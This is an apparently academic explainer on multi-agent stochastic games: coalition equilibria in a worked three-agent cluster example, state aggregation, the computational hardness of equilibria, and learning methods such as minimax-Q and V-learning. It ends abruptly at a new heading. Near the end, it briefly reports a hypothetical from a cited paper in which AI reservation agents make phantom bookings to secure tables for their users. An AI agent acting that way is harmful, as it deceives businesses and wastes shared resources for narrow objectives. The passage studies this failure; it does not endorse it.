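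*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) covers games in which the agents decide only when to stop and the payoffs follow a random process. With three agents, a near-equilibrium always exists. With more than three, the paper proves that one exists if, roughly, the information that arrives each period includes a continuous random draw. Whether one exists without this condition is unknown.

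Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite game with any number of agents has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a device sends each agent private recommendations during play. The device needs to store only its own earlier signals, and the agents punish only those who deviate from its recommendations. This result is weaker than proving that an equilibrium exists among independent agents, because the device coordinates their randomness.

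### Gains by several agents together

In all these theorems, equilibrium means only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose any two of three agents can together seize the cluster permanently and divide its total value of 10, while an agent acting alone can achieve nothing. An equal split that nobody challenges is an equilibrium because no agent can gain by striking alone, even though two agents who strike together can raise their values from 3.33 to 5 each.

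No other division solves the problem. The three values add up to at most 10, so the two agents with the least have at most 6.67 between them. Together they could take 10 and split it so that both are better off. An equilibrium is called strong if no group can make all its members better off by changing strategies together. This game has no strong equilibrium, so Fink's theorem does not extend to strong equilibria.

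Threats of punishment may not help either. Agents 2 and 3 usually have to act together to punish agent 1 for betraying them, but if agents 1 and 2 jointly betray agent 3, only agent 3 is left to punish them. Konishi and Ray's condition accounts for joint moves, but it allows alliances to keep changing instead of requiring one that no group would leave.

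## A three-agent example worked through with numbers

In the following invented game, an agent keeps a resource by paying a second agent not to join a third. A cluster pays its holder 1 per period. Any two of the three agents can be allied, but never all three. A state names the holder and the allied pair, if any, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 states. The agents are interchangeable, so there are only three kinds of state:

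- **N (3 states).** There is no alliance. The holder receives 1 and allies with one of the other two agents, chosen at random. H follows.
- **H (6 states).** The holder has a partner, and the third agent is the outsider. The holder receives 1 and pays its partner $s$. If the holder refuses to pay, or the partner joins the outsider, L follows. Otherwise H continues.
- **L (3 states).** The two non-holders are allied and attack at no cost, while the holder still receives 1. With probability $p$ they win, each has an equal chance of getting the cluster, and N follows. Otherwise L continues. The holder can't buy off an attacker.

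In H, the holder and its partner choose at the same time, so a partner that leaves keeps that period's payment. The outsider receives nothing in H and always accepts the partner.

### The value equations

With three agents and 12 states there are 36 values, but an agent's value depends only on the kind of state and its role there. That leaves seven. Write $N_h$ for the holder's value in N and $N_o$ for that of each other agent. In H, the holder, partner and outsider have values $H_h$, $H_p$ and $H_o$. In L, the holder has $L_h$ and each attacker $L_a$. If the holder always pays and the partner always stays, then

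$$N_h=1+\gamma H_h,\qquad N_o=\gamma\left(\tfrac12H_p+\tfrac12H_o\right),$$
$$H_h=1-s+\gamma H_h,\qquad H_p=s+\gamma H_p,\qquad H_o=\gamma H_o,$$
$$L_h=1+\gamma\big[(1-p)L_h+pN_o\big],$$
$$L_a=\gamma\big[(1-p)L_a+p\left(\tfrac12N_h+\tfrac12N_o\right)\big].$$

These have the same form as the value equation of Konishi and Ray.

The equations for H give $H_h=(1-s)/(1-\gamma)$, $H_p=s/(1-\gamma)$ and $H_o=0$. Substituting these into the first line gives the values in N. In L, an attacker's value is the average of $N_h$ and $N_o$, reduced because victory takes time:

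$$L_a=k\cdot\frac{N_h+N_o}{2},\qquad k=\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The factor $k$ is the present value of 1 unit received in the period after the attack succeeds. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, $k=0.45/0.55$, or about 0.818.

The three agents' payoffs add up to 1 in every period, because the payment $s$ only moves income from one agent to another. Their values therefore add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, or 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. This gives a quick check on the figures and shortens the algebra.

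### The price of a partner

A partner receives $s$ this period whether it stays or leaves, so it stays if $H_p\ge L_a$. The values in N add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $N_h+N_o$ is that total minus the other non-holder's $N_o$, which is $\gamma s/(2(1-\gamma))$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma s/2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ and collecting the terms in $s$ gives the smallest payment that keeps the partner:

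$$s=\frac{2k}{4+\gamma k}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$ this is about 0.345, and the values are:

| State | Holder | Other agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 6.89 | 1.55 each | 10 |
| H | 6.55 | 3.45 for the partner, 0 for the outsider | 10 |
| L | 3.09 | 3.45 for each attacker | 10 |

The partner's value in H equals an attacker's value in L, so the holder gives its ally exactly what the ally could expect from the rival alliance. The ally runs no jobs for the holder and defends nothing. It collects more than a third of the cluster's income only because it could otherwise join the outsider.

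The partner is indifferent at exactly this payment, and the solution assumes that it stays. Konishi and Ray's conditions allow this because a joint move to L by the partner and the outsider would benefit only the outsider. Any payment slightly above 0.345 makes the partner strictly prefer to stay.

A more effective attack raises the price, as the table shows for $\gamma=0.9$.

| $p$ | $k$ | $s$ | Holder in H | Partner in H, or each attacker in L | Holder in L |
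|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.214 | 7.86 | 2.14 | 5.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.345 | 6.55 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.890 | 0.371 | 6.29 | 3.71 | 2.58 |

The price rises much more between the first two rows than between the last two. Attackers who win with probability 0.1 each period need ten periods on average, and at $\gamma=0.9$ that delay greatly reduces the value of winning. At 0.5 they need two, so a further improvement saves them little time. The outsider's value in H is 0 in every row. If the outsider found a better way to attack, the holder would pay its partner more and the outsider would still get nothing.

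As $\gamma$ approaches 1, delay stops mattering, so $k$ approaches 1 and $s$ approaches 0.4 for every positive $p$. This limit can also be found without the formula. After a successful attack, an attacker ends up as the lasting holder with probability 1/2, as the holder's partner with probability 1/4 and as the outsider with probability 1/4. The payment that equals the expected value of these outcomes satisfies $s=\tfrac12(1-s)+\tfrac14s$, which gives $s=0.4$.

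The holder would have to pay an ally more if the rival alliance lasted after winning. In the game, the attackers' alliance ends when they win, and one of them may become the next outsider. If the winners instead stayed together and split the cluster's income equally forever, an attacker's value at $p=0.5$ would be $0.818\times5$, or about 4.09, and the holder would have to pay 0.409 per period instead of 0.345. In the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, an arrangement can be stable because an alternative to it is unstable. In this example, the alternative's instability also reduces what the holder pays to maintain the arrangement.

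### When the holder gains by paying

The payment has to be worthwhile for the holder too. If it refuses once, it saves $s$ now and starts the next period in L instead of H. It should pay if

$$\gamma\,(H_h-L_h)\ge s.$$

The totals give the difference in brackets directly. A move from H to L leaves the partner's value unchanged and raises the outsider's from 0 to $L_a$, which equals $H_p$. Since the total is fixed, the holder must lose that amount, so $H_h-L_h=H_p=s/(1-\gamma)$. The condition is then

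$$\frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}\ge s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma\ge\tfrac12.$$

The chance that an attack succeeds cancels out, because a higher chance increases the harm from losing the partner and the amount the partner demands in the same proportion.

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, refusing saves the holder 0.345 but forfeits $0.9\times3.45$, or about 3.11. At $\gamma=0.5$ and the same $p$, the price is 0.16, and paying and refusing are each worth exactly 1.68 to the holder. At $\gamma=0.4$, paying is worth 1.46 and refusing is worth 1.50.

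No other departure needs checking, because the partner has no reason to leave and the agents make no choices in N or L. Testing one change of action at a time is enough, a principle that *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) also applies to Markov perfect equilibria.

The threshold of 1/2 depends on when L begins. A holder that refuses to pay keeps $s$ for one period, during which the old alliance still protects it. If L began immediately, the holder would compare $H_h$ with $L_h$, and paying would be better at every $\gamma$. Konishi and Ray's test also compares the values of two states, so it would not detect the incentive to refuse unless the modeller made refusal a separate state.

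The threshold is not only a matter of patience, since Heitzig writes the discount factor as

$$\gamma=(1-\beta)\,e^{-\rho\,\Delta t},$$

where $\rho$ is the agents' rate of impatience, $\Delta t$ the length of a period and $\beta$ the chance that the process breaks down in a period. Agents with almost no impatience would still refuse to pay if the game were more likely than not to end each week.

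A modeller who shortens the period has to change $p$ as well as $\gamma$, because attackers have less time in half a week. If each period is split in two, keeping the discounting and the chance of victory over the original period the same raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.949 and lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.293. The partner's price rises only from 34.5 to 35.2 per cent of the cluster's income.

### Other equilibria under the same rules

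The smallest sufficient payment is the natural choice if the holder sets the terms, but the rules also allow higher ones. If every future holder pays the same $s$, a holder is willing to pay up to

$$\frac{2\gamma k}{2+\gamma^2k},$$

or about 0.553 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$. Any fixed payment between 0.345 and 0.553 therefore supports a lasting alliance. At the top of this range the partner has a value of 5.53 and the holder only 4.47, so the agent that controls the cluster is the poorer of the two. The range shrinks to a single point at $\gamma=1/2$ and is empty below it.

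The alliance can also fail because both sides expect it to. Suppose holders always refuse to pay and partners always leave. Neither can save the alliance alone, since L follows if either one ends it, and a holder that pays a departing partner just loses $s$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, the holder's value in H is then 4.47, and the partner and the outsider have 2.77 each.

This is an equilibrium for every $\gamma$. It would remain one even if the partner saw the payment before deciding, because a partner that expects no further payments would rather start attacking now than a period later, so it takes the money and leaves. The holder and its partner would both do better in the equilibrium with payment, but the outsider would do worse, so the three would not agree on which equilibrium to play.

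### Leaving alliances out of the state

If a modeller records only who holds the cluster, three states remain, one for each holder. The state "agent 1 holds the cluster" covers four of the original 12: one of kind N, two of kind H and one of kind L. If the agents follow the equilibrium with payment, agent 1's chance of losing the cluster before the next period is 0 in N and H but $p$ in L. The probabilities for the next state therefore depend on more than the current holder, so the shorter description lacks the Markov property.

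*The Critical Horizon* (2026) credits Kemeny and Snell (1960) with a general test for merging states, which requires all the states in a group to have the same probabilities of moving to each group. The three kinds N, H and L pass this test. Every N or H state leads to H, and every L state leads to N with probability $p$ and to L otherwise. Merging states by kind is therefore safe, while merging them by holder is not, even though both leave three groups.

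The problem appears in a log that lists only the holder. Suppose that agent 1 holds the cluster, that H and L are equally likely at first, and that $p=0.5$. Agent 1's chance of losing the cluster in the first week is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If it keeps the cluster, L becomes less likely, since agent 1 would have lost half the time in L and never in H. The chance of L falls to 1/3, and the chance of a loss in the second week is 1/6. The chance of a loss falls to 1/10 after another week without one, and to 1/18 after a third. Given only this log, the chance of a loss depends on how long agent 1 has held the cluster, although tenure has no effect in the full game.

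Merging H and L also makes payoffs depend on the past, because agent 1 receives 0.655 per period in H and 1 in L. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a single-agent example in which merging two states likewise makes both the next state and the reward depend on the past.

If half of the recorded weeks came from H and half from L, a modeller who replaced the changing odds with an average would use a 0.25 chance of a loss. With that rate and no payments, the holder's value is 4.86, which is too low for H, where the true value is 6.55, and too high for L, where it is 3.09. The average also depends on the mix of weeks in the log, which depends on what the agents were doing during those weeks.

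The merged model's advice is worse than its forecasts. In the model, the chance of a loss is 0.25 whether or not the holder pays anyone, so paying a partner appears to have no benefit. A holder that followed this advice and stopped paying would save 0.345 but lose 3.11.

*The Critical Horizon* recommends adding information to the merged state until it passes the test, although this increases the number of states. To forecast the next holder, it is enough to add whether the other two agents are allied against the current one, which gives six states. These six states group N and H together, which works only while the agents keep to their strategies. If a holder in H refuses to pay, L follows, whereas N always leads to H. The six states also don't identify the partner. To work out what the agents should do, and not only what will happen if they keep to their strategies, the modeller needs to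 distinguish all three kinds of state and know who is allied with whom.

### Letting the holder buy off an attacker

The solution relies on the rule that the holder can't make a deal in L. Without this rule, the holder would want to make one at once, because moving from L back to H would raise its value from 3.09 to 6.55. The value of the attacker that became its new partner would stay at 3.45, so a small extra payment from the holder would make both better off.

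The equations for $L$ assume that a failed attack leads to another attack, and $k$ adds up the whole series of attempts. If the holder can break up the alliance, the series may end early, and the equations fail because $k$ no longer measures what an attacker can expect. The partner's price came from $L_a$, so the price has to change as well.

The new price depends on the details of the deal. Suppose that after each failed attack the holder picks one of the attackers at random, offers it the usual $s$ per period, and returns to H with it. The other attacker becomes the outsider. An attacker's value is now

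$$L_a=\gamma\big[p\left(\tfrac12N_h+\tfrac12N_o\right)+(1-p)\,\tfrac12H_p\big].$$

Setting $H_p=L_a$ as before gives

$$s=\frac{\gamma p/2}{1+\gamma^2p/4-\gamma(1-p)/2},$$

which is about 0.257 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, down from 0.345. Each attacker now risks being left out when its ally makes a deal, so joining the rival alliance is worth less and the holder can keep its partner for less. The holder's value in H rises from 6.55 to 7.43, although in equilibrium it never has to buy anyone off.

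The threshold of $\gamma\ge1/2$ still applies after this change because the total is still fixed and $H_p$ still equals $L_a$.

If the holder could make its offer before the attack, a single payment $s$ would not fully describe the deal. By changing sides, an attacker would give up its chance of winning that period, so it would demand more than an existing partner demands to stay. After the switch, the holder would have no reason to keep paying the higher amount. The attacker would foresee this and insist on part of the money in advance. The modeller would then need a separate signing payment in L, and a rule for when both attackers compete for it.

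## Computing and learning strategies as the number of states grows

The three-agent example had 12 states and was small enough to solve by hand. Larger games soon become too big for that. Suppose $n$ agents hold $K$ identical units between them, and the state also records a coalition structure. The agents can hold the units in

$$\binom{K+n-1}{n-1}$$

different ways. The number of coalition structures is the Bell number $B_n$, with $B_0=1$ and

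$$B_{n+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}B_k.$$

Each term covers the cases in which $k$ of the other $n$ agents are outside the newest agent's group, and those $k$ agents can group themselves in $B_k$ ways. The number of states is the product of the two counts. The table is for ten units and five actions per agent.

| Agents | Ways to hold the units | Coalition structures | States | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
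| 3 | 66 | 5 | 330 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 52 | 52,052 | 3,125 |
| 7 | 8,008 | 877 | 7,023,016 | 78,125 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 115,975 | about 10.7 billion | 9,765,625 |

The transition rule needs a list of probabilities for each combination of state and joint action. That makes 41,250 lists for three agents and about $10^{17}$ for ten. Recording alliances as a network would require even more lists, since ten agents can form about 35 trillion networks.

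The number of joint actions multiplies with each new agent, because each brings its own choices. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts the number for 20 agents with five actions each at about 95 trillion. Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* describes an exception in which several agents divide the 1,000 controls of a power plant among themselves, so adding another agent leaves the number of joint settings unchanged. This exception doesn't apply to agents that choose whom to support or attack, because each new agent adds a new decision.

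### Why even small games can be hard

With 330 states and five actions, one agent has more than $10^{230}$ stationary strategies that don't randomise. This number alone does not make a game hard, because standard methods can find a best response to fixed strategies without checking each alternative, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Shapley's iteration is similarly fast for two agents with opposed interests and a fixed discount factor.

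In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In a typical one, a huge set of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. One known point has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line from the known point can't loop back and has to stop somewhere. But a short program can describe a line with more points than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

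Deng and colleagues first show that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard in stochastic games as in matrix games, where it is already PPAD-complete with two agents. This follows because a stochastic game with one state and $\gamma=0$ is a matrix game. They then show that it is no harder, reusing the formula for revising strategies from the existence proof in the section on equilibrium. A small change in the strategies changes the revised strategies by at most a known multiple of that change, and strategies that the formula leaves almost unchanged are close to an equilibrium. Finding such strategies is a problem in PPAD.

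Adding states and future play thus keeps the problem in the same complexity class. However, the class measures difficulty relative to the length of the game's description, which for ten agents already includes $10^{17}$ lists of probabilities.

These results concern the worst case. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), if no fast method solves every problem in PPAD, then every fast algorithm fails to find a sufficiently accurate equilibrium in infinitely many two-agent games. Many other games may still be easy. The three-agent example was easy because its agents were interchangeable and its total payoff was fixed.

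### Minimax-Q

Shapley's iteration requires the transition rule. An agent that does not know the rule can learn from play instead. In 1994 Littman proposed a method for two-agent zero-sum games called minimax-Q. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ of what the agent can expect in state $s$ if it chooses $a$ and its opponent chooses $o$. It works as follows:

1. Set every $Q(s,a,o)$ and every state's value $V(s)$ to 1, and make all actions equally likely.
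2. In the current state, pick an action at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise, follow the current strategy.
3. Observe the payoff $r$, the opponent's action and the next state $s'$, and update one entry:
$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,].$$
4. Treat the entries for $s$ as a matrix game. Find the mix of actions with the highest guaranteed payoff, use it as the new strategy in $s$, and set $V(s)$ to that payoff.
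5. Reduce the learning rate $\alpha$ slightly and return to step 2.

The contested cluster used to illustrate Shapley's iteration can also illustrate a single learning update. Suppose agent 1 has correctly learned the three entries that are 10, 10 and 0, and estimates the entry for waiting while agent 2 leaves the cluster open at 6. Solving the matrix gives $V=7.14$. Agent 1 now waits, agent 2 leaves the cluster open, and nothing changes hands, so the new evidence for that entry is $0+0.9\times7.14=6.43$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the entry moves halfway from 6 to 6.43, reaching 6.21. This raises $V$ to 7.25 and agent 1's probability of waiting from 0.714 to 0.725. Further updates of this kind move $V$ towards its true value of 7.60.

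The older method, Q-learning, ignores the opponent's action and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It therefore learns strategies that don't randomise, which an opponent can exploit in games with simultaneous moves.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested both methods on a simple soccer game. Two players occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. Each chooses to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the two actions happen in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A goal is worth one point. After a goal, the players return to their starting positions and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball.

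Like the cluster, the ball is an indivisible resource with one holder. The two players can be arranged in $20\times19$ ways and either can hold the ball, which makes 760 states. A defender can take the ball by standing where the attacker wants to go, so an attacker who moves predictably may never get past.

Littman trained four strategies for a million steps each. He tested them against a player that moved at random and against a simple rule-based strategy he had written himself. Then he held each strategy fixed and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each strategy won.

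| Method | Training opponent | Against random player | Against hand-written rules | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Tests against the random player could not distinguish the strategies. Tests against the hand-written rules were misleading, because the strategy that did best happened to have a perfect defence against those particular rules. Only tests against the challengers showed that both Q-learning strategies could be beaten every time.

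After a million steps of training, the better of Littman's two minimax-Q strategies won three games for every five it lost to its challenger, though Littman described it as only barely beatable. An optimal strategy would break even against any challenger, so a million steps were not enough for minimax-Q to learn one.

In his retrospective, Littman says that he could not at first prove that minimax-Q converges, but later worked out conditions for convergence with Csaba Szepesvári. He also accepts the criticism of the experiment that an uncooperative opponent can keep the learner away from large parts of the game, where it will play badly. He prefers the guarantees of a later method, R-Max, which builds a model of the game and assumes the highest possible payoff in states it has rarely visited. The learner is therefore drawn to those states and plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial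 number of steps.

Minimax-Q also assumes that whatever helps the opponent hurts the learner. In the three-agent example, a holder that expected the worst from both other agents would assume its partner would leave no matter how much it paid. So it would never pay and would lose an alliance that benefits both sides. Littman later doubted that general-sum games can be meaningfully solved, which fits both difficulties described so far. An equilibrium can be very hard to find, and when there are several, an agent that has found one still doesn't know whether the others will play it.

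### Coordinating by a shared signal

A less demanding form of equilibrium is easier to compute in matrix games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the device. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent gains by departing after hearing its part. In a matrix game, the conditions for both are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find either equilibrium quickly.

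With more than one period, it matters whether the agents can remember the signal. In the earlier game with the unowned cluster, worth 10, one coin toss, made before the game began, settled who would claim it and gave each agent an expected payoff of 5. An agent that ignores the toss can at best wait a week and then claim the cluster if the other agent hasn't. This is worth $\tfrac12\times0.9\times10=4.5$, less than the 5 from following the toss, so the coin toss gives a coarse correlated equilibrium.

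Now suppose the device tosses a new coin each week and the agents forget the old one. An agent that always claims the cluster would then expect 7.27, because the other agent backs off half the time and a dispute subtracts only 2 from the payoff and adds a week's delay. To deter this, the device has to recommend disputes. The best such device that treats the agents alike recommends a dispute with probability 5/9 each week, and each agent expects only 2.22.

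The second kind of device produces a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the recommendations depend only on the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard with two agents who take turns and a fixed discount factor. In a turn-based game only one agent's action matters in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

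Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that turn-taking is not the cause, because the problem remains PPAD-complete when both agents act at once and only one of them influences the next state, provided that both influence the payoffs. In these games, however, fast methods can find an equilibrium that uses one random draw at the start, like the coin toss above.

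Both papers prove that it is hard to find recommendations that are nearly in equilibrium from every state. If the recommendations need only be nearly in equilibrium on average over the starting states, hardness at a fixed level of accuracy depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Roughly, this conjecture says that a certain circuit puzzle stays hard even if a solution may break a small fixed share of its rules. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of 25 September 2026 on the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has announced a proof, but still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

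### What fast methods give up

Recommendations that may change with the date are much easier to compute than stationary ones, because each step uses future values that are already known. In a stationary solution, those values depend on the recommendations one is trying to find. At $\gamma=0.9$, if payoffs are the same size each week, those after week 46 make up less than 1 per cent of the discounted total. One can therefore ignore them, solve a linear program for every state in week 46, use the results as the future values for week 45, and continue backwards to week 1.

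This method needs the transition rule and has a variable for every joint action. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid both requirements for games that last $H$ periods and then restart. Each agent learns separately and keeps one value for each state and period instead of an entry for each joint action. In each period it takes three steps:

1. It draws an action from its current strategy, and observes its own payoff and the next state.
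2. It moves the value of the current state towards the payoff plus the value of the next state, with a bonus that encourages it to try rarely visited states.
3. It adjusts its action probabilities with a method that works even if the payoffs change arbitrarily, as they may when the other agents are learning too.

After training, the agents use a shared random seed to select strategies from earlier in training, instead of just using their latest ones, so that in every state all agents use strategies from the same past visit to that state.

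The number of training episodes required for a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the size of the largest individual action set. Earlier guarantees grew with the number of joint actions instead of $A$. For ten agents with five actions each, this factor falls from 9,765,625 to 5.

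The number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to the number of states, $S$. With ten periods, five actions, payoffs of at most 1 per period and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives about 16.5 billion episodes for the game with 330 states and about $5\times10^{17}$ for ten agents and 10.7 billion states, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some of this may be due to the method or its analysis, but Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the episodes any method needs, and that bound also grows in proportion to $S$.

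The result is also weaker than a Markov perfect equilibrium. The agents need a common random seed, which the owners of different programs may not accept, and their choices depend on past states. In general-sum games, the strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers only agents who deviate alone, so two allies might still gain by ignoring the seed together. Daskalakis and colleagues offer a method whose recommendations depend only on the current state and the time step. The training data it needs grows linearly with the number of agents, but it too requires shared randomness.

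### Agents that learn at the same time

V-learning's guarantee covers a mixture of past strategies because the agents' latest strategies may never settle. Agent 1 is learning how reliable agent 2 is while agent 2 is still learning how unreliable it can be without being punished. As agent 2 changes its strategy, agent 1's old observations no longer describe agent 2's current behavior.

Payoffs may not show that learning has failed to converge. Garrido-Merchán simulates a standard learning process for rock, paper, scissors in which the players start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The probabilities circle the equilibrium of one third each, and after 50,000 small steps they are no closer to it. The average payoff is zero throughout, so a chart of payoffs would look as if learning had finished. A better test is how much a new opponent could gain against the current strategy, which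 Littman's challengers measured.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study whether agents learn more steadily if they keep trying actions that look worse. Each agent in their model estimates the value of its actions in every state and slowly shifts its probabilities towards the better ones. It also receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight of $\eta$. For two actions, let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds that the agent chooses one over the other, and let $D$ be the difference between their values. In suitable units of time,

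$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D-\eta z.$$

When the agent doesn't explore, $\eta=0$ and its preference for an action is the sum of all that action's past advantages. Exploration makes old advantages fade over a time of about $1/\eta$, so a strong preference lasts only if the action continues to be better.

The first test is a two-state version of matching pennies. In one state agent 1 wins if the coins match, and in the other it wins if they differ. The state changes whenever agent 1 plays heads. Without exploration, the strategies move in closed cycles at $\gamma=0$ and chaotically at $\gamma=0.95$, where a change of 0.001 in the starting probabilities eventually leads to very different behaviour. With exploration at $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, all ten simulated starting points led to the equilibrium, in which both agents play heads half the time in each state.

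The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Any defection moves the agents to a degraded state, where they receive nothing and from which they have a 5 per cent chance of returning each period. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.5$, only about half of the starting strategies lead to cooperation. At $\eta=1.5$, the agents learn to cooperate from every starting strategy that gives both actions some probability.

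The equation shows why. If agent 2 almost always defects, cooperating lowers agent 1's payoff by one unit and changes nothing else, so $D=-1$ and agent 1's preference settles at $z=-1/\eta$. Agent 1 then cooperates about 12 per cent of the time at $\eta=0.5$ and 34 per cent at $\eta=1.5$. When both agents cooperate a third of the time, they sometimes jointly keep the game in the good state. This makes cooperation more valuable, so both begin to cooperate more.

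Too much exploration undermines cooperation. Solving the study's equilibrium condition for $\eta=3$ gives two stable outcomes, one with almost full cooperation and one with about 52 per cent. At $\eta=5.5$ the only stable outcome is about 51 per cent cooperation, so the agents choose almost at random. The useful range of $\eta$ depends on the size of the payoffs, because doubling all of them has the same effect on these outcomes as halving $\eta$.

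The equations assume that value estimates adjust much faster than strategies. In the matching pennies simulations, the learning rates were 0.01 for value estimates and 0.0000001 for strategies. Both tests show that exploration can help agents return to cooperation. Because they have only two agents and two states, with no holdings or alliances, they don't show whether exploration would help agents keep a particular ally.

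### Making the state smaller

If the agents are interchangeable, states that differ only in the agents' names can be treated as one. With ten units of resources, this reduces the number of states from 330 to 64 for three agents and from 52,052 to 769 for five. The merged states still record, for example, that the richest agent is allied with the poorest, but not which agents these are.

The method assumes that agents in the same position behave alike, which can exclude the best equilibria. In the game with the unowned cluster, this assumption excludes both peaceful equilibria. Without a shared signal, the only equilibrium left is the worthless one with repeated disputes.

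For very large groups, a mean-field model records only how many agents are in each situation. Ten agents can hold ten units in 92,378 ways, but these reduce to 42 when the model counts only how many agents hold each amount. Researchers can then train a single strategy against these counts instead of one strategy per agent. Under suitable conditions, the error from applying this model to a finite group of $n$ agents shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Garrido-Merchán calculates this factor as 0.316 for ten agents and 0.032 for a thousand, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the game, and concludes that the guarantee is uninformative for the two to 25 agents in most benchmarks.

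Counts can show that 40 agents have a partner but not who is whose partner, so an agent relying on them can't reward its ally or punish the one that betrayed it. The approximation also requires each agent to have little influence on the total, which fails if a few allies hold most of the resource.

Grouping similar states keeps the agents' names but rounds their holdings. For example, the state might record only whether each of three agents has a low (0–2), medium (3–5) or high (6–10) number of units. With ten units in total, there are 13 possible combinations of levels, and combining these with the five coalition structures gives 65 states. But an agent that starts with ten units and gives an ally one each week stays at "high" for four weeks and drops to "medium" in the fifth. The chance of a drop depends on how long the payments have gone on, which the state no longer records, so the Markov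 property fails. An agent that plans with the rounded states may also act as if payments don't reduce its holdings until its level drops.

Neural networks replace the table of values with a function that estimates the value of any state, including states the agent has never visited. The number of parameters doesn't have to grow with the number of states, but the estimates can be wrong where small differences between states matter. In the three-agent example, the holder's value when the other two are allied against it is less than half its value when it has a partner, even though the holdings are the same. A network trained mostly on peaceful weeks could learn to rely on holdings and miss this difference.

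Approximate methods can also have narrower guarantees. One algorithm in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) learns a coarse correlated equilibrium restricted to a chosen class of strategies. If that class has no strategy for abandoning a particular ally, a player could still gain by abandoning that ally despite the guarantee.

Another approach, factorisation, builds the value of a joint action from smaller parts. The simplest version adds one number per agent. Suppose agents 2 and 3 gain nothing by attacking alone but gain 10 by attacking together. If each attack contributes 0, the sum for both is also 0, so the model can't represent the reason for their alliance. Adding a term for each pair fixes this example, but an attack that needs three allies would require a term for each group of three, which increases the number of terms again.

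## How well the model's assumptions fit AI agents

An AI agent that runs for weeks acts many times and changes the conditions of its own later choices. If it uses up its computing budget on Monday, it has fewer options on Tuesday. Its aims often partly conflict with other agents' aims, because their owners compete for the same servers or customers. A stochastic game covers all of this, while a Markov decision process leaves out the other agents' choices and a repeated game leaves out the changing conditions.

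*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. The evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants, although every system has met its own objective. In a stochastic game model of this case, the state would include the remaining tables, and each booking would change what the other systems face next.

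Researchers also write many training environments in this form. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) trains language models in two-player, turn-based Markov games and lists resource competition and cyber security among the applications. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where language models play each other, defines each game by its players, states, actions and rewards. The model fits these environments exactly because the software stores a state and computes the next one. Outside such environments, nobody has written down a transition rule, so the fit depends on the assumptions examined below.

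### Training an agent as if it were alone

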